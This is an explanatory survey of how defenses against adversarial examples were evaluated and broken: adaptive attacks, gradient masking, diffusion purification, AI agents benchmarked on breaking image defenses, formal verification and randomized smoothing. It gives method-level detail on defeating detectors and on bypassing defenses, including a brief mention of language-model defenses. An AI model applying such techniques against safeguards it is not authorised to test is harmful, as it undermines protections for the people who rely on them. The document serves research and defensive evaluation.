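The first of the three studies, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), tested ten detectors, which try to reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. The detectors came from the first seven papers to propose any. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks but 81% of those from the stronger attack, and it also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures as adversarial.

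Carlini and Wagner then gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector. One digit classifier had an eleventh label, "adversarial", and had caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples made without regard to it. They attacked this classifier directly, aiming for a particular digit each time. Every attack succeeded, and the average ℓ2 size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. When the detector was a separate network, they merged its output with the classifier's into a single eleven-label function and attacked that. Against such attacks, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

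Carlini and Wagner's first attack on a defense didn't always work. One detector ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged pictures whose predictions varied. It still caught 60% of the examples from the first attack tailored to it, because the attack's loss function ranged over several orders of magnitude and no single constant could balance it against the size of the change to the picture. Carlini and Wagner then defeated the detector without using that loss, so an evaluator who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the defense worked.

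Athalye and colleagues took every paper accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. There were nine, and seven relied on masked gradients. Adaptive attacks broke six of the seven completely and Defense-GAN partly. These are four of the seven, at the budgets that their designers had used:

| Defense | What it does to the picture | Accuracy in the designers' own tests | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
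|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, rounds, compresses or rebuilds it | Over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes its size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces it with a similar picture that a generative model rates as more likely | 46% | 9% |

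The paper that proposed the random resizing defense called an attack over more of the random choices "computationally impossible", but researchers later used EOT to carry it out.

Thermometer encoding's designers also tested a version with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples. Their direct attack left 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples made for a different model left only 67%. A direct attack should do better than an attack on a substitute, so theirs must have been faulty, but they missed this sign. The adaptive attack left 30%, which is worse than the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding, probably because the model had been trained only against the faulty attack.

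The two defenses that withstood the attacks both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce their accuracy below what the designers had claimed.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences and broke all thirteen, cutting accuracy well below the published figures. Most of the defended models were no more accurate under attack than a baseline model.

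Almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Often they had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Others had added so many terms to the loss that even maximizing it perfectly could have produced a picture that failed as an attack. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced, and they required no new techniques. Against several detectors, for example, Tramèr and colleagues changed a picture until the network's internal values for it matched those for an ordinary picture from another class.

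None of these studies gives a failure rate for defenses in general. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that illustrated different ideas, and Carlini and Wagner chose the earliest detectors. The 2018 study comes closest because it covers all the qualifying papers at one conference. Still, the repeated failures are hard to dismiss, and they have continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed defenses with stronger adaptive attacks.

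### Purification with diffusion models

A more recent series of re-evaluations concerns purification, which cleans a picture before classifying it. The best-known method, DiffPure (2022), adds random noise to drown out the attacker's change, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures step by step. The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

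DiffPure is hard to attack for reasons that have little to do with robustness. It is randomized, it runs a large network many times in a row, and storing every step to compute an exact gradient takes more memory than most evaluators have. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against such defenses to these three obstacles.

DiffPure's designers saved memory with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient with a numerical solver and is only as accurate as the solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps, few enough to calculate the gradient directly, and averaged over the randomness. They compared the results for four defenses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

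| Defense | Robust accuracy with the older gradient method | Robust accuracy with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.38% (adjoint) | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% (BPDA) | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% (BPDA) | 33.48% |
| DISCO (no diffusion model) | 47.18% (BPDA) | 0% |

AutoAttack, the standard test, was weaker here than PGD with averaging. Even with the improved gradients, it left DiffPure at 63.60%, almost 17 points higher than PGD with averaging did.

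BPDA did even worse, leaving DiffPure at 81.45%, probably because it treats purification as if it left the picture unchanged. As in the rounding example, that only makes sense if the step barely changes the picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and JPEG compression barely alter clean pictures, while diffusion models make substantial structured changes. The stand-in gradient therefore no longer matches what the defense does.

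Evaluators have since found ways to obtain exact gradients. *ADBM* (2024) and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) both store only some intermediate results and recompute the rest when needed, which saves memory but takes more time. The second paper also found DiffPure and GDMP less robust than first claimed.

Randomness also causes a problem that better gradients don't solve. Most tests submit each adversarial example once, but a real attacker can try again. If purification fails on a picture 20% of the time, ten attempts have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that single-run tests understate this risk. It also finds that averaging the gradient over all the random outcomes can mislead an attack, and that concentrating on the vulnerable outcomes works better. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner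 and Yu, 2024) traces much of purification's apparent robustness to errors in how earlier attacks calculated gradients. Its later conference version concludes that the defense collapses once evaluators account for randomness and repeated attempts.

A small test in *Keep It Real* (2025) gives an idea of how much computing such an attack takes. It used 64 correctly classified pictures and a weakened purifier with only nine diffusion steps. The attack took two days on two data-center graphics processors and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%, or nine pictures. These studies used different models and different rules for counting a success, so their figures can't be read as a single decline. But they all found that the first evaluations were too favourable.

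### The 2019 checklist

After the 2018 study, Carlini and colleagues turned its lessons into a checklist, published in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Its first part covers flaws severe enough to invalidate a claim of robustness. It tells evaluators to:

- State a precise threat model, and assume that the attacker knows how the defense works.
- Attack the whole defense, with a loss function suited to it.
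- Release the code and the trained model.
- Report clean accuracy, and for defenses that reject inputs, how often they reject ordinary ones.
- Check that many-step attacks beat single-step ones, and that a larger budget always helps the attacker.
- Plot success against the budget, up to the point where every attack succeeds.
- Confirm that the adaptive attack beats all others, picture by picture.
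- Describe every attack with its settings.

The second part applies to many defenses. It recommends trying attacks that use no gradients and attacks made for a similar model, averaging over the randomness in random defenses, and using BPDA for parts of a defense that have no derivative. Doubling the number of attack steps shouldn't improve the attack's result. The third part lists tests for special cases, such as trying at least 10,000 random changes per picture or removing parts of a defense to see which ones matter.

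Carlini and colleagues warn in the same paper that these items are neither necessary nor sufficient, and their first item is "Do not mindlessly follow this list". Some of the strongest defenses of the time didn't satisfy every item, and the researchers expected some worthless defenses to satisfy them all.

Athalye and colleagues named five signs of gradient masking: single-step attacks beat many-step ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks without a size limit still fail, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and a larger perturbation budget doesn't help. They rightly warned that the signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defense was sound.

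In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection. This defense adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. They trained models on 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255. Under ordinary PGD, noise raised accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When PGD averaged its gradients over 25 runs, accuracy with noise fell to 44.50%, below the 50.94% without it, so the noise made the model weaker. Other versions of the defense showed the same pattern under PGD.

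Checklists have also been hard to apply well because each item needs judgment. The designers of GDMP and ADP tested their defenses with BPDA, which the 2019 checklist suggests for some defenses but which was the wrong tool for these two. Motivation is another difficulty, because Carlini and colleagues ask designers to try as hard as they can to break a defense they have spent months building.

The thirteen defenses broken in 2020 are a limited test of the checklist, since eight of them date from 2018 or 2019 and their designers can't have had it for long. The later purification papers are better evidence that published advice alone wasn't enough.

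### Can anyone standardize an adaptive attack?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs its own. One objection to this whole approach is that if the result depends on the evaluator's skill, robust accuracy partly measures that skill. Two equally robust models can get different scores because one faced a better attacker, and designers who attack their own defenses badly report higher robustness.

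One reply is that a weak evaluator can only make a defense look too good, and that anyone can check a successful attack. This is why the checklist emphasizes releasing code and trained models. The first evaluation then doesn't have to be the best one, as long as someone else also tries to break the defense.

The checklist also recommends testing the evaluator by trying any new attack on defenses already known to be broken and on models with a deliberate flaw. If the attack fails there, its failure against a new defense is no evidence that the defense works. Passing this test shows only that the evaluator can find known flaws.

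Another option is to standardize the procedure for one family of defenses at a time. Lee and Kim did this for diffusion purifiers. They recommended using PGD with averaging, and calculating the gradient directly if memory allows or shortening the purification process if it doesn't. This advice was much better than what it replaced, but within about a year Wang and colleagues had found the fault in averaging.

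Tramèr and colleagues tried to teach others how to design attacks tailored to a defense. For each of the thirteen defenses, they set out their first guesses, the experiments that followed and the reasons for each change. Earlier papers had usually shown only the attack that worked, so readers couldn't learn how anyone had found it.

The objection seems right about comparisons between unusual defenses, whose scores may reflect different amounts of effort. It is less persuasive as an argument for fixed tests, because a test such as AutoAttack also depends on the skill of the people who built it and can't adjust when a new defense breaks its assumptions. The more practical difficulty is that skilled evaluators are scarce and the work is slow. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as attacking them.

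### AI agents as evaluators

AI agents, here language models that write and run code on their own, might do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether they can. The agent gets the code of an image defense, a budget and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered pictures that the defended model misclassifies. Human researchers publish papers on this same task, and a program can score the result.

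Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they began their search for defenses with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv over ten years. A simple text classifier cut these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and a language model cut those to 1,652 that might propose a defense. The researchers then selected 211 papers by hand that certainly proposed one, had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of that code wouldn't run even after a few hours of work, usually because it needed outdated libraries or lacked instructions. They could reproduce 46 papers, which gave 51 implementations, since some papers contain several defenses and some defenses have more than one implementation.

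AutoAdvExBench also includes 24 defenses from a Google self-study course. These were also published in the literature, but they were rewritten for the course to be as short and clear as possible. Comparing them with the defenses in their original research code shows how much of the difficulty of breaking a defense comes from working with that code.

In the July 2025 conference version, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the teaching versions but only 37% of the real implementations. Success on the teaching versions was also a poor predictor of success on the real implementations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4, both from Anthropic, broke similar shares of the teaching versions (75% and 79%, respectively), but 13% and 30% of the real implementations.

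The earlier version has lower scores but shows where agents got stuck. Its best agent on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, went through four stages:

| Stage | Real defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model in a standard form | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working single-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working many-step attack | 11 |

The agent failed on 29 defenses before it reached the attack stage, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. This kind of preparatory work also takes up human evaluators' time. The later failures are more worrying for this work. When a defense masked its gradients and the many-step attack made no progress, the agent never found the right fix. In one case it replaced a difficult step with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixel values, which was useless for the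 attack.

An attack succeeds in the benchmark if it reduces accuracy to below half of its clean value. This standard is looser than in the human studies, where researchers try to build the strongest attack they can. Carlini and colleagues also warn against using their results to judge any single defense, because they may have run some defenses with poor settings. Some successes may not reflect understanding, since a search without gradients is enough to break many defenses. Memorization seems to have mattered less, since agents did not do significantly better even when given the published attack.

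Neither version of the paper covers the models of 2026, and agents improved quickly during 2025. The best single agent's success rate on real defenses rose from 21% in the earlier version to at least 30% in the later one. By March 2026, researchers were using agents to design new attack algorithms as well as apply existing ones. The earlier agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, far less than a specialist's time, so a developer could afford to run several on every new model. If they found no adversarial examples, the developer would still need someone who understands the defense to judge whether the agents had attacked it properly.

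## Proving robustness by formal verification

An adversarial example may exist even if every attack tried on an image fails. A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a budget, and tries to determine by proof whether any change to the input within the budget alters the network's decision.

Verifiers work with the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. A network is robust on an input x if

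min over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of margin(x + δ) > 0

The lowest margin that an attack finds may be higher than the true minimum, but never lower. A verifier computes a lower bound on that minimum. If the bound is positive, the network is robust on the input being tested, even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. If it is negative, either an adversarial example exists or the bound is too pessimistic.

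A sound verifier never certifies an input as robust when an adversarial example exists. A complete verifier always finds either a proof or an adversarial example, given enough time. Incomplete verifiers are usually much faster, but they sometimes return "unknown", and running them longer doesn't help.

### Why exact answers are costly

Most networks in this research use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise.

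If the state of every unit were fixed, the network would be a linear function, and linear programming could find the lowest margin efficiently. But a change within the budget can switch the state of some units. Each of these undecided units doubles the number of cases, so n of them can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 undecided units, that limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that no shortcut is likely to work for every ReLU network, because the problem is NP-complete. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a classic puzzle with a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables. Each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a condition on q₁, q₂ and q₃:

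1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition requires at least one of three terms to be true. A network can compute 1 for each condition that is satisfied and 0 for each that is not, then add up the results. The total can equal the number of conditions only if some choice of values satisfies them all. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a method that can.

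NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and many real networks are easier to verify. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, delays fixing a unit's state until necessary and can often ignore most of the units. They tested it on 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs, when earlier tools could handle only 10 to 20 units in a single layer. Proof time still rose steeply with the budget. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at the smallest of five budgets and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at the largest.

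### Interval bounds, linear bounds and branch-and-bound

A small example shows how verifiers avoid going through every case. Take a network with one input, x, which may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Here, y is the absolute value of x, so its true range is 0 to 1. Suppose a developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, layer by layer. Here each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds the sum between 0 and 2, which is too wide to prove the claim. A sum of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x. Interval bounds are exact for a single linear unit. For the linear classifier in the first section, they give a shift of 0.96, the same as the attacker's best change. The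 error comes from combining units and tends to grow with every layer.

Linear bounds keep track of x. If the value z entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two bounds, x cancels and the upper bound is exactly 1, which proves the claim. The lower bound depends on the slopes α. Using the same slope for both units gives 0, the true minimum, but a slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second gives the looser bound −1.

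Branch-and-bound can make even interval bounds exact here with a single split on the sign of x. If x is between 0 and 1, the first unit equals x and the second is 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit is 0 and the second equals −x, so y again lies between 0 and 1.

Linear bounds aren't always enough on their own. Over the same inputs, the function

y = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

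has a maximum of 0.5. Interval bounds give 1, and the best linear bounds of this kind give 0.75. If the verifier splits on the sign of x, both units are inactive for negative x, so y is 0. For positive x the first unit is simply x, and the linear bound drops to 0.5, the true maximum.

For a whole network, branch-and-bound usually goes like this:

1. Run an attack. If it finds an adversarial example, stop.
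2. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise, choose an undecided unit and create two subproblems, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. For a network with few inputs, split the input range instead.
4. Compute new bounds for each subproblem and drop those with a positive lower bound.
5. Keep splitting the rest until none are left, an adversarial example turns up or time runs out.

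With 20 undecided units, the worst case is 1,048,576 subproblems, and ten more units multiply that by 1,024. The search is usually much shorter, because one split can fix the state of many other units and tighter bounds rule out whole groups of subproblems.

### VNN-COMP 2026

The best public evidence on what verifiers can do comes from the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools took part. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit.

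A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, zero for a timeout or an "unknown", and −150 for an incorrect answer. On a set of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 instances, but incorrect answers on 86 others brought its total to −3,270, which counted as zero. The top tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100 and the organizers scale the others relative to it, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

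The rules limit the total time for a benchmark to six hours, although two benchmarks exceeded this. That leaves 20 seconds for a sentence classifier, 100 seconds for an image from CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) and an average of 20 minutes for the largest image network. Teams chose among Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. Ten of the thirteen tools used a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. A company could use more time and hardware.

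These are the four leading tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one:

| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Proofs | Counterexamples | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 736 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,822 |

α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, tunes the slopes α of its linear bounds and combines them with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It also solved all 245 instances of a smaller second track. SuperSimple runs PGD and then linear bounds, without any branching. It found most of the counterexamples that the winner found, but only about a quarter as many proofs, so most of the difficulty lies in proving robustness rather than refuting it.

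Two developers built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organizers recorded no incorrect answers from it. Writing a competitive verifier no longer seems to take years of specialist programming, although Vibecheck combines methods from earlier research.

α,β-CROWN solved 93.8% of the main track, but the share varied a great deal between benchmarks:

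| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ImageNet classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
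| Traffic-sign classifiers | About 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The tiny sentence classifiers raise the overall figure, since they account for nearly a third of all instances. But the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that basic linear bounds could already verify, which makes it harder than a random sample of images would be. On the traffic-sign networks, which use binary weights, the tools found counterexamples but did not prove any properties.

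Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. No other tool's results contradicted them, but this is weak confirmation because the benchmark's designers had removed almost every image with a known adversarial example. They warn that the remaining set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

The ranked teams may tune their tools for each benchmark, and α,β-CROWN's team proposed seven of the 24, one of them with outside researchers. So a developer shouldn't expect the same success rate on a network unlike those in the benchmarks.

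A different set of results gives a better idea of what verification achieves on a full test set. Before the competition, one benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for two of the CIFAR-10 networks:

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy | Proven robust | Timed out | Range for robust accuracy |
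|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, the network's robust accuracy is known to within about 1.3 percentage points, far more precisely than attacks alone could establish. But the network misclassifies over 40% of unaltered images. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison is far more accurate on both unaltered and attacked images, but only an upper bound on its robust accuracy is known. A developer therefore has to choose between a poor classifier with a weak guarantee and a much better one without any.

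Progress since 2025 is hard to measure. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 64.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances. A year later, it solved 80.0%. But NeuralSAT also improved on that benchmark, from 56.0% to 68.5%, though both years' reports list the same version of its code, so some of the gain may come from easier instances. On the vision transformers, α,β-CROWN's share barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.5%.

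### Rounding errors and unchecked proofs

The mathematics of linear bounds assumes real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can only store numbers 8 apart at that size. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the computer does the subtraction first, the result is 1.

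A network layer may add thousands of products, and different processors may add them in different orders, so rounding can give the same network slightly different scores on two machines. A proof in real arithmetic that the margin is at least 0.5 will normally still hold on a real machine, but a proof that it is at least 0.00001 may not, because rounding could shift the scores by more than that. The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding, so its result can be wrong even for real arithmetic unless it allows for the error. PyRAT's developers say that it allows for this error when it runs on an ordinary processor.

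This became a practical problem in 2025, when the organizers found counterexamples that worked on one type of hardware and failed on another. They published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples missing the target by up to one millionth. With no tolerance, a tool called NNV came first on CIFAR-100 with 190 claimed proofs and a score of 100. With the tolerance, counterexamples contradicted 19 of those claims and its score fell to zero. Rounding may not be the only reason, since one of NNV's methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees.

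Tolerance creates its own difficulty. If it applies to the input, an image just outside the budget can count as a counterexample, even though the network is robust to every change within the budget. In 2026 the organizers therefore required every counterexample to stay exactly within the budget. They ran it through a fixed version of the network software and sorted the results into three groups:

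- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
- If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it gets full points, but a tool that claimed a proof keeps its points too.
- If the output misses by more than that, the counterexample is incorrect.

Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to the same question and both get full points. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. It seems sensible for a competition, but it leaves borderline cases undecided. Anyone relying on a proof for a running system would need to know the margin and the largest possible rounding error on the system's hardware.

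Errors in proofs are also harder to notice than errors in counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. In the competition, a claimed proof usually counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. For instance, SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the most promising ones and may report a property as proven if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", but the tool still got a perfect score on two benchmarks.

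The competition includes two benchmarks intended to catch mistakes. The first turns 100 3-SAT puzzles with known answers into networks, using a method based on the one in the NP-completeness proof. α,β-CROWN got all 100 right, while SuperSimple received 14 penalties. The second, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that are hard for PGD to find. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of its 60 instances and received a penalty on the other. These results are reassuring about the leading tool, but the test problems are small and artificial. Requiring proofs that an independent program can check would be a better safeguard. Katz and colleagues suggested this in 2017, and the competition's organizers still consider it a long-term goal.

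### What a proof leaves out

Such a proof normally covers one input. If a verifier proves robustness for 60% of a test set, 60% is a good estimate of the share of similar images it could verify, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will be robust on the next picture a camera takes. Developers also have to repeat the proofs whenever the network's parameters change.

Katz and colleagues tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once, which they called global robustness. They ran two copies of a network on any two inputs that are close together and tried to prove that the outputs stay close too. Using two copies doubles the number of ReLUs, and many more of them are undecided because the inputs can be anywhere. They succeeded only on small networks.

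A proof also covers only the changes in its specification. A classifier with proven robustness at 8/255 may fail if someone rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object. Verifiers can handle some other changes if a developer can describe them mathematically. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers camera movement in indoor scenes, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 instances. Camera movement is a realistic change, but the benchmark's movements are unrealistically small, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

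The proof usually doesn't cover the system around the model either. In the sentence-classifier benchmark, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. The designers rewrote each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting lists, and the verifier checks every point in the box. The proof doesn't cover new wordings that land outside the box, so an attacker who finds one could exploit it. It also leaves out the language model, which is far larger than the classifier. Similarly, a proof that the collision-avoidance networks give the intended advice doesn't establish that aircraft following it will avoid each other.

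Some benchmarks also use networks that nobody would deploy. One object-detection benchmark uses a version of YOLOv2, a well-known model, in which the main part was replaced with a much smaller network. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and a standard component was replaced with one that is easier to verify. They classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the perturbation budget is 1/255, an eighth of the usual one.

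The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, nearly 1,300 times as many. But the number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. Several tools solved every instance for a family of networks with up to 67 million parameters, because these networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide up the input range. VGG-16 was also easier to verify than one would expect from its size, because some of its 18 instances allow changes to only a single pixel.

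The transformer results better show how far verification is from handling production models, because modern language models have the same basic design. The winning tool gave no answer on 77 of 200 images, even though the transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters and the perturbation budget was very small. Faster hardware and longer time limits would settle some of these cases, but there is no sign that branch-and-bound will soon work on models with billions of parameters. Certificates based on random noise can cover much larger image classifiers because they don't require analyzing the network's individual units, but they hold only with a stated probability.

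## Certificates from random noise and from Lipschitz bounds

Two kinds of certificate avoid the unit-by-unit analysis of branch-and-bound verifiers. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over the classifier's answers on many noisy copies of the input, so it works with any classifier. Lipschitz-bounded networks have layers that limit how fast the scores can change, so the scores show how far an attacker would have to move the input to change the answer. Researchers use both methods mostly for changes measured in the ℓ2 norm.

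### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Smoothing turns an existing classifier, the base classifier, into a new one. The new classifier's answer for a picture is the label that the base classifier gives most often to noisy copies of it. The noise is Gaussian, which means that every pixel value moves by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard procedure for certifying a picture:

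1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label, say "dog".
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many it labels "dog".
3. From that count, calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of "dog". The statistical formula for this gives a bound that is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If p is above one half, return "dog" and a certified radius R. Otherwise abstain.

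The second step needs fresh copies because the first one picks the label for its high count, so reusing those copies would bias the estimate upwards. The radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, giving 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "dog". The lower bound p is then about 0.99, and R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. No change with an ℓ2 length below 1.16 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, unless the bound was too high, which is rare.

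This one-sided formula is conservative because it counts every vote against "dog" as a vote for a single other label. If "dog" gets 60% of the votes and no other label gets more than 10%, the formula certifies a radius of 0.13 at σ = 0.5. A two-sided version, which also uses the runner-up's share, certifies 0.38.

### Why noise can prove something here

Testing a classifier with random noise reveals almost nothing about its worst case, as the linear classifier in the first section showed. Smoothing avoids this problem by predicting the class that gets the most votes across noisy copies of the input. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 picture by an ℓ2 distance of about 28, so an attacker's change of length 1 shifts the noisy copies only slightly, and most of the votes stay the same.

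To turn this into a proof, Cohen and colleagues fix a change δ and look for the least favourable base classifier, the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves by δ. It still has to label a share p of the copies "dog" before the move. The least favourable arrangement turns out to be a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "dog" on the near side. Only the noise along δ then matters, and this is an ordinary normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original picture, so after the move the share of "dog" is

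Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a change of length 0.5 leaves "dog" at least 91% of the votes, and a change of length 1 leaves it at least 63%. At length 1.16, the share can fall to one half. No other base classifier with the same p can do worse, so a radius of 1.16 holds for all of them.

For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. The classifier in the first section has 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a score of 0.5, so the boundary is 0.5/(0.01 × √3,072) ≈ 0.90 away. Under noise with σ = 0.5, the classifier labels about 96.4% of noisy copies correctly, and the formula converts this rate to a radius of 0.90.

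### The price in samples and accuracy

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, p is 0.001 to the power of 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, and R is about 3.8σ. The procedure can't certify a larger radius even if the base classifier gives the same label to every input. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, and reaching 5σ takes about 24 million.

Certifying one picture took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on a consumer graphics card. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer noisy copies of the picture. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close to call. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can change a picture so that the vote is nearly tied, which makes the classifier abstain most of the time. The change can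 stay within the certified radius, and the abstentions could be enough to disrupt a running system.

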